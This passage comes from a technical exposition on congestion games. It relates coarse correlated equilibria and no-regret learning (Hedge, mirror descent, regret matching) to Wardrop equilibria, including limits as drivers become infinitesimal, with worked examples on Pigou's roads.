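| 0.9 every day | 0.91 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 0 on one day in 100, otherwise 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The last two rows show two ways average regret can equal 0.01. A tenth of the drivers can take the wrong road every day, or all of them can take it on one day in a hundred. The root-mean-square share of drivers on the wrong road is 0.1 in both cases.

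Because the gap is the square root of the regret, the guarantee improves slowly. Hedge's bound for two choices brings average regret down to 0.01 after about 3,500 days, and halving the gap would take 16 times as long. Hedge does much better than its bound here. With the same step size and an even split on the first day, fewer than 1 per cent of the drivers remain on the fixed road after 3,500 days.

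### The general theorem

The published version of *Correlated Equilibria in Large Anonymous Bayesian Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2025) proves the same result for every nonatomic game with a convex potential. Each coarse correlated Wardrop equilibrium is a probability distribution over Wardrop equilibria, all of which have the same costs. Congestion games qualify if the cost of each resource is continuous and never falls as load increases.

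The proof needs a potential $\Phi$ that rises at the rate $c^k_a(y)$ as population $k$ puts more traffic on choice $a$. Rosenthal's integral has this property. Let $z$ be any fixed flow.

1. A convex function lies on or above each of its tangents. Applying this to the tangent at $y$ gives
$$\Phi(y)-\Phi(z)\le\sum_k\sum_a\bigl(y^k_a-z^k_a\bigr)\,c^k_a(y).$$
2. Averaging over the mediator's draws, with $z$ held fixed, gives
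$$\mathbb E[\Phi(y)]-\Phi(z)\le\sum_k\Bigl(\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_a y^k_a\,c^k_a(y)\Bigr]-\sum_a z^k_a\,\mathbb E\bigl[c^k_a(y)\bigr]\Bigr).$$
3. The last sum is the average cost of dividing population $k$ among its choices in the fixed proportions given by $z$, at the prices the mediator's traffic produces. It can't be less than the cost of putting the whole population on its cheapest fixed choice. By the coarse condition, that is at least what the population pays for obeying, so no bracket is positive.

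Let $z$ minimise $\Phi$. The average of $\Phi(y)$ is then at most the minimum of $\Phi$, so the mediator must draw a minimiser with probability 1. Every minimiser is a Wardrop equilibrium, which completes the proof.

Step 1 uses the convexity of the potential. The costs on a particular day give only the slope of the potential at that day's flow. Because the potential is convex, this slope limits how far the potential at that flow can be above its minimum. Without convexity, the potential could drop much further than the slope suggests, and correlated equilibria can then include flows that are not Wardrop equilibria.

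Step 3 relies on the nonatomic assumption. With finitely many players, a driver who commits to a road adds to its load, so the cost of committing, which the coarse condition compares with the cost of obeying, is higher than in the formula.

### Different equilibria, same costs

The mediator may still have some choice if there are several Wardrop equilibria. For example, if two roads both take 10 minutes at any load, every division of the traffic is an equilibrium, and the mediator can vary the division freely without changing anyone's journey time.

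Krichene and colleagues give a short argument that each road in a congestion game has the same cost at every Wardrop equilibrium. The equilibria minimise a convex potential, so they form a convex set, and the potential stays at its minimum along the straight line between any two of them. The potential is a sum of one convex term for each road. If any term fell below the straight line between its endpoint values, the total would fall below the minimum, so every term must be linear between the two equilibria. The slope of a road's term is its cost, so the road has the same cost at both. Koessler and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers to extend the conclusion to any convex potential.

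A mediator therefore can't improve on Wardrop equilibrium for anyone. On Pigou's roads, an even split would lower the average cost from 1 to 0.75, but no scheme that lets drivers opt out can achieve that split. Koessler and colleagues credit Díaz and others with showing earlier, in 2009, that on parallel roads no correlated equilibrium has a lower total cost than the best Wardrop equilibrium.

With three drivers, the dispatcher's envelopes helped by preventing accidental crowding. If each driver tosses a coin to choose between two roads, the standard deviation of the share on one road is 0.29 with three drivers and 0.0005 with a million. When a continuum of drivers randomise independently, the flow equals its average with probability 1, as Krichene and colleagues proved, so there is no accidental crowding for the envelopes to prevent.

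Both of the odd equilibria found earlier on small networks therefore disappear. In the first, two drivers on three identical links could share a link a third of the time, and it was the same link whenever they shared. Suppose instead that one unit of traffic uses the links and each link's cost equals its load. Obeying then has an expected cost of $\mathbb E[x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2]$, which is at least 1/3 and equals 1/3 only if the traffic divides equally every day. At least one link has an average load of 1/3 or less, so the coarse condition can hold only under that equal division. In the toll game, two drivers paid a pointless toll because the coin flip that came with it kept them apart. With a continuum of drivers, an even split separates them without a coin flip, and nobody pays the toll in any coarse correlated Wardrop equilibrium.

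A 1997 theorem by Neyman shows how much the result depends on infinitesimal players. It covers games with a convex potential in which finitely many players choose from convex sets, such as firms that divide their freight among routes. Every correlated equilibrium of such a game is a mixture of Nash equilibria. Koessler and colleagues point out that this doesn't extend to coarse correlated equilibria, since Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta found a game of this kind with one correlated equilibrium and a more efficient coarse one. The slope of the potential in Neyman's setting is a player's marginal cost, which includes the player's effect on the unit cost of their own traffic. The coarse condition concerns total costs, so it no longer controls the right-hand side in step 1. An infinitesimal driver has no effect on the unit cost, so comparing marginal costs and comparing total costs give the same result.

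The theorem also assumes that everyone knows the cost functions. Suppose road A costs 0 on clear days and 1 on days with an accident, the two kinds of day are equally likely, and road B always costs 1/3. Drivers who can't tell the days apart all take B. A mediator who knows about the accidents can send everyone to A on clear days and to B on accident days, which halves the average cost to 1/6.

Koessler and colleagues use these costs to show that the collapse fails when the state is unknown. The mediator can send everyone to A on a random half of the accident days, and drivers will still obey, because a recommendation of A usually means the road is clear. No equilibrium with one fixed flow for each kind of day puts everyone on A during an accident.

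### From equilibrium to no-regret traffic

The inequality in the proof applies equally well to a history of play. Replace the mediator's draws by the flows $y(1),\dots,y(T)$ on $T$ successive days. The bracket for population $k$ in step 2 is then at most $R^k(T)/T$, where $R^k(T)$ is the sum of its members' regrets. With $\Phi_{\min}$ for the lowest value of the potential,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\bigl[\Phi(y(t))-\Phi_{\min}\bigr]\le\frac1T\sum_k R^k(T).$$

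Krichene and colleagues proved this inequality, which bounds the average excess potential by the average regret, for days with unequal weights. On Pigou's roads the excess potential is $(1-X)^2/2$, so the general bound on the mean squared gap is $2e$, only twice the exact value.

Each term on the left is at least zero, so good days can't offset bad ones. If the right side is 0.01, the excess is above 0.1 on at most a tenth of the days. As regret vanishes, three things follow:

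- The empirical distribution of flows approaches the set of distributions over Wardrop equilibria.
- The average cost approaches the Wardrop cost, which is the same at every equilibrium.
- The average flow approaches the set of Wardrop equilibria, because the potential of an average is no more than the average of the potentials.

Koessler and colleagues derive these conclusions for any nonatomic game with a convex potential. Drivers only need low regret on the traffic that actually occurs, so they can use different learning rules, even ones that would perform poorly against some opponents.

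In a finite game, by contrast, players can reach any coarse correlated equilibrium by following a prearranged schedule. A continuum of drivers could also repeat a schedule of flows, but their average regret could vanish only if every flow in the schedule were a Wardrop equilibrium.

### What "on most days" means

The link between regret and Wardrop equilibrium is older than the theorem on correlation. Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010), in *Routing Without Regret*, proved it in work that they first presented in 2006. They measured a day's distance from equilibrium in money or minutes instead of potential. The measure is the total cost of the day's traffic minus what it would cost if everyone could take their cheapest route at that day's prices:

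$$G(y)=\sum_k\Bigl(\sum_a y^k_a\,c^k_a(y)-\gamma^k\min_b c^k_b(y)\Bigr).$$

The gap $G$ is zero exactly at a Wardrop equilibrium. With one unit of traffic, a gap of $\varepsilon$ means that at most a share $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of drivers could each save more than $\sqrt\varepsilon$ by switching routes. On Pigou's roads, $G$ is $(1-X)^2$.

Their argument follows each road's load over time. Let $x^t_e$ be the load on road $e$ on day $t$, and let $\bar x_e$ be its average. Since costs never fall with load, the quantity

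$$V_e=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\bigl(c_e(x^t_e)-c_e(\bar x_e)\bigr)\bigl(x^t_e-\bar x_e\bigr)$$

is never negative. It also equals the average total cost that drivers paid on the road, minus what they would have paid if the average load had used it every day at the same prices. This is the extra cost of being on a road mostly when it is busy, as in Pigou's example.

The sum of $V_e$ over all roads is at most $\varepsilon$, because the average flow is a fixed mixture of routes, and drivers with an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ have an average cost at most $\varepsilon$ above that of the mixture. If no road's cost function has a slope greater than $s$, then the squared change in a road's cost on any day is at most $s$ times that day's term in $V_e$. Each road's cost therefore has a mean squared deviation of at most $s\varepsilon$ from its cost at the average load. With a slope of 1 and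 a regret of 0.01, the root-mean-square deviation is at most 0.1.

Once the cost of every road is nearly steady, the best fixed route in hindsight is nearly the best route on most individual days too. Suppose there are $m$ roads with costs between 0 and 1, and the longest route has $h$ of them. Blum and colleagues proved that on all but a share $m(s\varepsilon)^{1/4}$ of the days,

$$G(y(t))\le\varepsilon+2\sqrt{\varepsilon sh}+2m^{3/4}(s\varepsilon)^{1/4}.$$

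Both expressions tend to zero with regret, but the fourth roots make the bound weak. On Pigou's roads, a regret of 0.01 gives an upper limit of 1.27 on a gap that cannot exceed 1. By direct calculation, the gap is more than 0.1 on at most a tenth of the days. The general formula gives the same conclusion only if regret falls to about $7\times10^{-7}$. Blum and colleagues suspected that the daily bounds were looser than necessary.

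The average flow has better guarantees. If costs are straight lines, a road's cost at the average load equals its average cost, so the average flow's gap is at most $\varepsilon$. For other costs the bound is $\varepsilon+2\sqrt{\varepsilon sh}$. Standard learning rules bring the gap below $\delta$ in a number of days proportional to $1/\delta^2$ for straight-line costs and $1/\delta^4$ in general.

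No result of this kind can cover every day, because a no-regret rule may occasionally try a bad road, and all the drivers may do so at once. Blum and colleagues also considered whether the same drivers could be in the badly placed minority every time. Each driver's own regret guarantee prevents this. In the long run, a driver's average cost can't be much higher than the cost of the cheapest route on most days.

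### Why the slope matters

Blum and colleagues showed that some dependence on the steepness of costs is unavoidable. In their example, one link has zero cost up to a load of 1/3, the other has zero cost up to 2/3, and each has a cost of 1 beyond its limit. All traffic has zero cost only if exactly 1/3 of it uses the first link and 2/3 uses the second.

Suppose the load on the first link is slightly above 1/3 on odd days and slightly below on even days. Just over a third of drivers incur a cost of 1 on odd days and just over two thirds do on even days, so the average cost is just over 1/2. Always taking the same link would cost exactly 1/2 on average, so regret is close to zero. But every day one link has zero cost and at least a third of the traffic uses the other, so the gap $G$ never falls below 1/3.

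These costs jump, whereas the general theorem requires continuous ones, but a very steep continuous rise has much the same effect. The flow almost exactly matches the equilibrium flow every day. Its excess potential is tiny, and the bound on average potential does not depend on the slope of the cost functions. The slope matters only when we translate a small error in traffic into an error in cost.

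Nearly flat costs cause the opposite difficulty. If one road takes 10 minutes and another 10.01 at any load, all the traffic can be on the slower road with a regret of only 0.01 minutes a day. Blum and colleagues therefore measured closeness to equilibrium by cost instead of by the distance between flows.

### When the flow itself converges

Daily traffic may keep leaving equilibrium even if regret per day tends to zero. On Pigou's roads, suppose everyone takes the fixed road on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the variable road on all other days. Each exceptional day adds 1 to every driver's regret, since the variable road was empty. After a million days total regret is only 7, so regret per day tends to zero. The average flow approaches equilibrium even though the daily flow never converges.

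Krichene and colleagues separate these two kinds of convergence. They weight each day by a factor $\eta_t$ that shrinks to zero slowly enough that the weights sum to infinity, and define regret with the weighted costs. If weighted regret becomes negligible relative to the total weight, the weighted average flow approaches the set of Wardrop equilibria. The daily flow also approaches this set if we leave out a set of days whose share of the total weight tends to zero, which in the example are the powers of ten.

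To remove the exceptional days, they restrict how drivers learn. The starting point is the replicator equation, a model of gradual change in which $x_a$ is the share of a population on route $a$, $c_a$ is the route's cost and $\bar c$ is the population's average cost. Apart from a constant that sets the speed,

$$\frac{dx_a}{dt}=x_a\,(\bar c-c_a).$$

Krichene and colleagues study rules that shift traffic in small steps toward routes with below-average delay, in proportion to the traffic those routes already have. The steps can contain errors, as long as their combined effect becomes negligible. Krichene and colleagues proved that if the flow follows such a rule and weighted regret vanishes, the flow itself converges to the set of Wardrop equilibria.

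The proof combines the potential with regret. Under the replicator equation, the potential falls at a rate proportional to the size-weighted sum of the cost variances within each population. It stops falling only when each population's used routes all have the same cost. As the steps shrink, the daily flow follows the continuous path more closely, so it can approach only flows with this property.

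Some of those flows aren't equilibria. If every driver takes Pigou's fixed road, they all have the same travel time, so the replicator equation leaves them there, even though the other road is empty and would take no time. Vanishing regret rules this out because it forces the average potential down to its minimum, and a flow that stayed away from equilibrium would keep the average higher.

Hedge belongs to this class when its steps shrink, because for a small step $\eta$ the factor $e^{-\eta c}$ is close to $1-\eta c$. In the version Krichene and colleagues study, each day's cost is multiplied by that day's step size, which is also the day's weight in the regret. Their convergence result for Hedge requires the steps to have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, so steps of $1/t$ qualify but steps of $1/\sqrt t$ don't. With steps of $1/t$, the bound on average weighted regret falls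 slowly, as $1/\ln T$.

One simulation ran Hedge on a network with two populations that share a link, with step sizes of $20/(10+t)$ and each population initially divided evenly among its routes. The flows oscillated while the steps were large, then settled at the equilibrium.

The convergence theorem concerns the flow of a whole population, which needn't follow the same rule as its members. It does if they all start with the same probabilities and use the same rule with the same step sizes. The theorem also assumes that all populations use the same sequence of step sizes, and Krichene and colleagues left open whether different drivers could use different sequences. Shrinking the step sizes also matters, because Hedge with a large fixed step size can produce traffic that never settles and may be chaotic.

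## From a continuum to many small players

With a continuum of drivers, a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is an exact mixture of Wardrop equilibria. A city has finitely many drivers, and each adds a little to the traffic on whatever road they take, so a CCE among them need not be an exact mixture. How far it can be from such a mixture depends on the largest player's share of the traffic.

### Two links and n drivers

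Suppose $n$ drivers, each carrying a share $1/n$ of the traffic, choose between two identical links, and the cost of a link equals its load. At the Wardrop equilibrium, half the traffic takes each link. Let $X$ be the share of traffic on link 1 in some CCE.

On a given day, obedient drivers face a delay of $X$ on link 1 and $1-X$ on link 2, so their average delay is $X^2+(1-X)^2$. A driver committed to link 1 faces a delay of $X$ if the scheme would have sent them there anyway, and $X+1/n$ otherwise, because their own car adds to the load. Averaged over drivers, this delay is $X+(1-X)/n$. For link 2, the average is $1-X+X/n$.

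The coarse condition holds for every driver and both links, so it also holds for the average over all of them:

$$\mathbb E\bigl[X^2+(1-X)^2\bigr]\le\tfrac12\Bigl(1+\tfrac1n\Bigr).$$

The left side equals $\tfrac12+2\,\mathbb E[(X-\tfrac12)^2]$, which leaves

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(X-\tfrac12)^2\bigr]\le\frac1{4n}.$$

Drivers who each choose a link by tossing a fair coin reach this limit exactly. This is a Nash equilibrium, because each driver expects the same load from the others on both links, and it gives $X$ a variance of $1/(4n)$. So on these links, no CCE spreads the traffic more widely around the even split than independent coin tosses do.

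| Drivers | Largest mean squared gap | Root-mean-square gap | The same gap in cars | Highest average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.354 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.505 |
| 10,000 | 0.000025 | 0.005 | 50 | 0.50005 |

The Wardrop cost is 0.5. The excess cost falls as $1/n$, much faster than the gap in traffic, which falls as $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 drivers, a typical day under coin tossing has about 50 too many cars on one link, which raises the average cost by one part in 10,000.

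Drivers who are still learning add a second error. If their regret per day averages $r$, the bound becomes $1/(4n)+r/2$. For 100 drivers, the two terms are equal when $r$ is 0.005, and Hedge's regret bound falls to that level after about 14,000 days. For 10,000 drivers, the regret bound would take about 140 million days to fall far enough for the terms to be equal. In a large crowd, the guarantees therefore allow far more error from unfinished learning than from the size of each driver.

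### A theorem for general networks

Monnot and Piliouras extended the argument to any congestion game with small players. They fix the number of roads, routes and player types, where players of the same type have the same available routes, and assume that the slope of every cost function lies between two positive constants. If no player controls more than $w$ of the traffic, then in any CCE, with probability at least $1-O(w^{1/4})$, at most a share $O(w^{1/8})$ of the players could gain as much as order $w^{1/8}$ by switching. Here $O(w^{1/4})$ means at most a constant times $w^{1/4}$, where the constant depends on the network and the costs but not on the number of players.

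Write $x_e$ for the random load on road $e$ and $\bar x_e$ for its average in the CCE. The proof has four steps.

1. Compare obeying with two ways of opting out. In deviation A, a player always takes the route with the lowest average cost. In deviation B, the player draws a route at random, in the proportions in which players of that type use the routes on average. For an infinitesimal player, obeying costs no more than A, and A no more than B, as in the proof for a continuum. A small player adds at most $w$ to any load, so the comparison holds up to an error of order $w$. Adding it up over all players gives
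$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_e x_e\,c_e(x_e)\Bigr]\le\sum_e\bar x_e\,\mathbb E\bigl[c_e(x_e)\bigr]+O(w).$$
2. Chebyshev's sum inequality gives the opposite comparison. Since costs never fall with load, $\mathbb E[x_e\,c_e(x_e)]\ge\bar x_e\,\mathbb E[c_e(x_e)]$ on every road. The two sides can therefore differ by at most order $w$. Their difference is the sum of the quantities $V_e$ that Blum and colleagues used for daily traffic, so
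$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_e(x_e-\bar x_e)\bigl(c_e(x_e)-c_e(\bar x_e)\bigr)\Bigr]=O(w).$$
3. Because slopes have a positive lower bound, each product in this sum is at least a constant times $(x_e-\bar x_e)^2$. The mean squared gap between the loads and their averages is therefore of order $w$.
4. The mean absolute gap is then of order $\sqrt w$, so it exceeds $w^{1/4}$ with probability at most of order $w^{1/4}$. Otherwise, all route costs are within order $w^{1/4}$ of their values at the average loads. The average flow is itself close to equilibrium, so the total that players could save by switching is of order $w^{1/4}$. If more than a share of order $w^{1/8}$ could each save more than order $w^{1/8}$, the total would be larger than that.

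Step 1 uses the upper bound on slopes to limit how much one player's arrival can raise a cost. Step 3 uses the lower bound because nothing would force the loads to concentrate on roads with flat costs.

The bounds in the final statement shrink slowly as the number of players grows. For 10,000 equal players, $w$ is 0.0001, so $w^{1/4}$ is 0.1 and $w^{1/8}$ is about 0.32. With all the constants set to 1, the theorem gives a 90 per cent probability that no more than 32 per cent of drivers could save 0.32 or more. A journey on the two links costs about 0.5, so a saving of 0.32 is nearly two-thirds of that cost. Yet when 10,000 drivers choose between the links by tossing coins, the possible saving stays below 0.02 on about 95 per cent of days. Bringing $w^{1/8}$ down to 0.01 would take $10^{16}$ drivers.

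The argument loses precision in step 4. The mean squared gap in step 3 already has the right order, since the coin-tossing drivers attain it. Bounding the probability directly from the mean square, without first bounding the mean absolute gap, would improve the exponents to 1/3 and 1/6. For 10,000 drivers, this would reduce 0.1 and 0.32 to about 0.05 and 0.22.

### Limits as the players shrink

Koessler and colleagues prove a limit theorem without any assumption about slopes. They consider a sequence of games in which player $i$ controls an amount of traffic $w_i$, called the player's weight. The total weight of each population stays fixed while the largest individual weight tends to zero. If we take a correlated equilibrium of each game, any limit of the resulting distributions over flows is a correlated Wardrop equilibrium. In a congestion game, where the potential is convex, any such limit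 is therefore a mixture of ordinary Wardrop equilibria.

They state this last result for correlated equilibria, but the same averaging proves it for coarse ones. Let $a_i$ be the choice recommended to player $i$ in population $k$, and let $y^{i\to b}$ be the flow after that player alone has moved to choice $b$. The coarse condition for this player is

$$\mathbb E\bigl[c^k_{a_i}(y)\bigr]\le\mathbb E\bigl[c^k_b(y^{i\to b})\bigr].$$

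Multiply both sides by $w_i$ and add up over the population. On the left, the weights of the players told to choose $a$ add up to the flow $y^k_a$. On the right, one player's move changes the cost of $b$ by at most some amount $\delta(w)$, where $w$ is now the largest weight. This gives

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_a y^k_a\,c^k_a(y)\Bigr]\le\gamma^k\,\mathbb E\bigl[c^k_b(y)\bigr]+\gamma^k\,\delta(w).$$

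Apart from the last term, this is the condition for a coarse correlated Wardrop equilibrium. The last term goes to zero as the players get smaller, because the costs are continuous and the set of possible flows is closed and bounded. The theorem for a continuum of drivers then applies to the limit.

The proof for coarse correlated equilibria is slightly simpler than the one for correlated equilibria, where Koessler and colleagues have to add up the inequalities separately for each recommendation.

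The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the distributions needn't converge to a single mixture. If a congestion game has several Wardrop equilibria, the sequence can keep moving among mixtures of them. The costs do converge, because every Wardrop equilibrium has the same costs. Any savings a mediator could offer drivers in the small games therefore disappear in the limit.

Koessler and colleagues also proved a converse, that every correlated Wardrop equilibrium is the limit of approximate correlated equilibria of finite games as the number of players grows. The most a player can gain by disobeying the mediator tends to zero in this limit. For each finite game, the mediator rounds each flow to a whole number of players and picks at random which players receive each recommendation.

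### Comparison with Nash equilibria

Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2023) proved the corresponding result for Nash equilibria in *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games*. As the largest weight tends to zero, the random loads in any sequence of Nash equilibria approach those of a Wardrop equilibrium. Players may have different weights, in which case the game may have no potential and no Nash equilibrium without randomisation, but the limiting game always has a potential.

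Independence makes the first half of the proof easy. In a Nash equilibrium players randomise separately, so the variance of the load on any road is at most

$$\tfrac14\sum_i w_i^2\le\tfrac14\,w\sum_i w_i,$$

which vanishes with $w$. This holds for any independent choices, whether or not they form an equilibrium. The equilibrium condition is needed only to show that the average loads approach Wardrop loads. In a CCE, a mediator could in principle send thousands of tiny drivers to the same road together. There the coarse condition itself has to rule out large swings, as it does in steps 1 to 3 of Monnot and Piliouras's proof.

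Cominetti and colleagues also give a convergence rate. If slopes lie between two positive constants and don't change too abruptly, each road's load has a root-mean-square distance of at most $\theta\sqrt w$ from its Wardrop value. The constant $\theta$ depends on the costs, the total traffic and the length of the routes. For the two links it is $\tfrac12+\sqrt2$, or about 1.9, so the bound for 10,000 drivers is 0.019, while the largest possible distance is 0.005. The constant grows without limit as the lower bound on the slopes approaches zero, and Cominetti and colleagues give a network on which the true distance also grows without limit.

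A CCE satisfies a bound of the same order. In deviation B, replace the average proportions with those of a Wardrop equilibrium, whose loads are $\hat x_e$. Suppose the total traffic is 1, no route has more than $h$ roads, and slopes lie between $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$. A player who commits to a route raises its cost by at most $h\,s_{\max}w$, so the coarse condition gives

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_e(x_e-\hat x_e)\,c_e(x_e)\Bigr]\le h\,s_{\max}w.$$

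At the Wardrop prices $c_e(\hat x_e)$, no other flow has a lower total cost, so $\sum_e(x_e-\hat x_e)\,c_e(\hat x_e)$ is never negative. Subtracting its average from the left side and using the lower bound on slopes,

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_e(x_e-\hat x_e)^2\Bigr]\le\frac{h\,s_{\max}}{s_{\min}}\,w.$$

On the two links, this limits the mean squared gap in $X$ to $1/(2n)$, twice the exact value. Correlation therefore increases the error by at most a constant factor, and the error still falls as the square root of the largest player's share.

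If some roads have flat costs, the same argument bounds the error in costs instead of loads. Even without a positive lower bound on the slopes, the root-mean-square difference between a road's cost and its Wardrop cost is at most $s_{\max}\sqrt{hw}$. With 20 roads on the longest route, slopes of at most 1 and a million equal drivers, the bound is about 0.0045.

### Drivers who are seldom on the road

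Players can also be small because they seldom travel. Cominetti and colleagues study a second sequence of games in which every player has weight 1 but travels with only a small probability, independently of the others. As the number of players grows and these probabilities shrink, the number of cars on each road approaches a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent, unlikely events. If a road carries 100 cars on average, the standard deviation stays near 10 even as the number of potential drivers grows.

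The average loads are again a Wardrop equilibrium, but of a game with different costs. A driver who takes a road adds one whole car to it, so the road's cost at average load $x$ is $\mathbb E[c_e(1+N)]$, where $N$, the number of other cars, is Poisson with mean $x$.

The difference can change which route drivers take. Consider a network with two outer routes, each made up of a narrow road whose cost equals its load and a wide road that costs 1. A free shortcut joins the two narrow roads into a third route. When $n$ drivers each carry $1/n$ of the traffic, nearly all of them take the shortcut in every Nash equilibrium once $n$ is large. When each driver has weight 1 and appears with probability $1/n$, nobody takes it, because a narrow road then costs anyone using it at least 1, which is no better than a wide road. In the limit, half the traffic takes each outer route at an average cost of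 2.5, while the shortcut would cost 3 on average.

The Poisson model may describe short periods of real traffic better than a fixed Wardrop flow. Cominetti and colleagues compare it with traffic counts from a road in Dublin, taken in ten-minute intervals on Thursday mornings over two years. The counts varied persistently from week to week, which is consistent with a Poisson model but not with a fixed flow. Their theorem for the Poisson case covers Nash equilibria, not CCE.

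### One player who stays large

A growing number of players is not enough to make the error vanish. *On two links*, let driver $i$ control a share $w_i$ of the traffic, and weight each driver's coarse inequality by that share. The calculation for equal drivers then becomes

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(X-\tfrac12)^2\bigr]\le\tfrac14\sum_i w_i^2.$$

Independent coin tosses also attain this bound, for any weights. The sum of squared shares lies between the square of the largest share and the largest share itself, so the bound tends to zero exactly when the largest share does.

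Suppose a haulier sends its whole fleet, a tenth of all traffic, down one of two links chosen by a coin toss, and a million small drivers make up the rest. The small drivers divide almost evenly, so the loads are about 0.55 and 0.45 every day. A small driver on the fleet's link could save about 0.1 by switching, but doesn't know in advance which link the fleet will take. This is a Nash equilibrium. Its root-mean-square gap is 0.05, the same as for 100 equal drivers, and adding more small drivers doesn't reduce it.

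Large players can also make correlation valuable again. *On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2008) compares the best correlated equilibrium of a game with its best Nash equilibrium. In one example, three players choose between two roads, and their payoffs are benefits instead of costs. The first road gives each user 24 when one player takes it, 12 when two do and nothing when all three do. The second always gives each user 8. The best Nash equilibrium has a total payoff of 32.

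A mediator can do better by choosing at random among the six arrangements in which the players don't all take the same road. The total is 32 half the time and 40 the other half, for an average of 36. A player told to take the second road receives 8 and would also average 8 by switching to the first, so nobody gains by disobeying. If these three players are large firms, thousands of small drivers with a negligible combined weight could join the game and hardly change these figures.

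Ashlagi and colleagues proved that, for any number of players from three upwards, the ratio between the best correlated and best Nash payoffs has no upper limit, even with only two roads whose payoffs never rise with use. Koessler and colleagues reconcile this with the limit theorem by pointing out that some players' weights in these examples don't tend to zero. In Ashlagi and colleagues' model, every player counts equally, but payoffs depend on the number of users and can be different functions for each number of players. One extra user can therefore matter as much among a thousand players as among three. In the limit theorem, the cost functions stay fixed and continuous while each player's contribution to the load shrinks.

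*In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) makes the same distinction for Nash equilibria and notes that convergence may require a very large number of players even when their individual effects vanish.

Delivery companies and navigation services may control a noticeable share of real traffic and can split it among several routes. Cominetti and colleagues leave this case open. They conjecture that as each other driver's share of traffic shrinks, the game approaches a mixed game in which a few large players split their traffic while a continuum of individual drivers responds to the same congestion.

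## Whether daily play settles down

The guarantees for no-regret learning concern averages over many days, so they don't establish whether daily traffic ever settles. Suppose one unit of traffic chooses between two identical links whose travel time equals their load, and everyone takes link 1 on odd days and link 2 on even days. The average flow is an even split, which is the Wardrop equilibrium, but each day all the drivers crowd onto one link and take twice as long as they would at equilibrium.

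That pattern has high regret, but daily play can fail to converge even when regret per day goes to zero, as with the drivers who all returned to Pigou's fixed road on days 1, 10, 100 and so on. Convergence depends on the learning rule, especially on how strongly it reacts to the latest costs.

### Small steps in atomic games

In 2009 Robert Kleinberg, Georgios Piliouras and Éva Tardos proved that in most atomic congestion games, if every player uses a version of Hedge with a small enough step size, play converges with high probability to a pure Nash equilibrium, in which nobody randomizes. The result is about the players' current probabilities, not an average over the past.

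The explanation starts with the expected potential $\Psi$, which is Rosenthal's potential averaged over the players' independent draws. If player $i$ takes choice $a$ with probability $x_{i,a}$, at expected cost $c_{i,a}$, and has an average cost of $\bar c_i$, then one round of Hedge with a small step $\eta$ changes $\Psi$ by about

$$-\eta\sum_i\sum_a x_{i,a}\,(c_{i,a}-\bar c_i)^2.$$

So $\Psi$ keeps falling until all the choices each player still uses have the same cost. Equilibria in which players randomize also meet this condition, but small disturbances usually push play away from them.

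An example with two drivers and two links shows why. Each driver's delay is 1/2 when alone on a link and 1 when sharing it. Let their probabilities of taking link 1 be $\tfrac12+u$ and $\tfrac12+v$. The expected potential is then $\tfrac54+uv$, which has a saddle at $u=v=0$. It rises if both drivers favour the same link and falls if they favour different ones. Near the saddle, each round of Hedge multiplies $u+v$ by about $1-\eta/4$ and $u-v$ by about $1+\eta/4$. Any shared preference for one link therefore fades, and the difference between the drivers grows until each has a link to themselves.

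The same thing happens more generally because $\Psi$ is linear in each player's own probabilities. At a fully mixed equilibrium, no player can change $\Psi$ by changing only their own probabilities. If two players can raise $\Psi$ by changing theirs together, reversing one player's change lowers it, so the equilibrium can't be a strict minimum.

### Mirror descent on a convex potential

In a nonatomic game, the potential is convex, so there are no saddles to worry about. Chen and Lu (2014), in *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games with Splittable Flows*, used this to prove that daily flows converge under a whole family of rules called mirror descent. Each population chooses its next flow $z$ to minimize

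$$\eta\,\langle c,z\rangle + B(z,y),$$

where $c$ lists the latest route costs, $y$ is the current flow and $B$ measures the distance from $y$ to $z$. The first term favours cheap routes and the second discourages large changes. If $B$ is half the squared ordinary distance, the rule is gradient descent. If $B$ is relative entropy, the rule is Hedge.

Each population uses only its own costs, but these are the slopes of the shared potential $\Phi$, so together the populations carry out mirror descent on $\Phi$. The slopes predict the change in $\Phi$ accurately only for small moves, with an error of at most $\lambda$ times the distance moved, for some constant $\lambda$. If every step size is at most $1/\lambda$, the distance term in the rule is at least as large as this error, so $\Phi$ never rises.

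Chen and Lu showed that $\Phi$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum after a number of days proportional to $1/(\eta\varepsilon)$ and stays there. Populations can use different step sizes, and $\eta$ is the smallest of them. For gradient descent and Hedge, Chen and Lu take $\lambda=mbd$, where $m$ is the number of roads, $b$ is an upper limit on how fast costs rise, and $d$ is the total number of routes available to the populations.

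For one population on two links with cost equal to load, $\lambda$ is about 4, so the theorem allows steps up to about 1/4. On these links, Hedge converges for steps up to 4 and gradient descent for steps below 2, so the general condition can be much stricter than necessary. *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* (Chen and Lu, 2016) extended the method to players who see only the cost of the route they took.

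### Regret matching needs no step size

Regret matching doesn't require choosing a step size. For each choice, the player keeps a running total of how much they would have saved by always making it. They then pick at random among the choices with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. A variant called regret matching+ resets any negative total to zero after each round.

The reset lets drivers respond sooner when conditions change. Suppose a driver would have spent 1,000 more minutes travelling by always taking a certain route, and roadworks elsewhere then make that route half a minute a day faster than the driver's actual choices. Under regret matching, the driver would ignore the route for 2,000 days. Under regret matching+, the route's total is zero when the change occurs, and the driver starts using it the next day.

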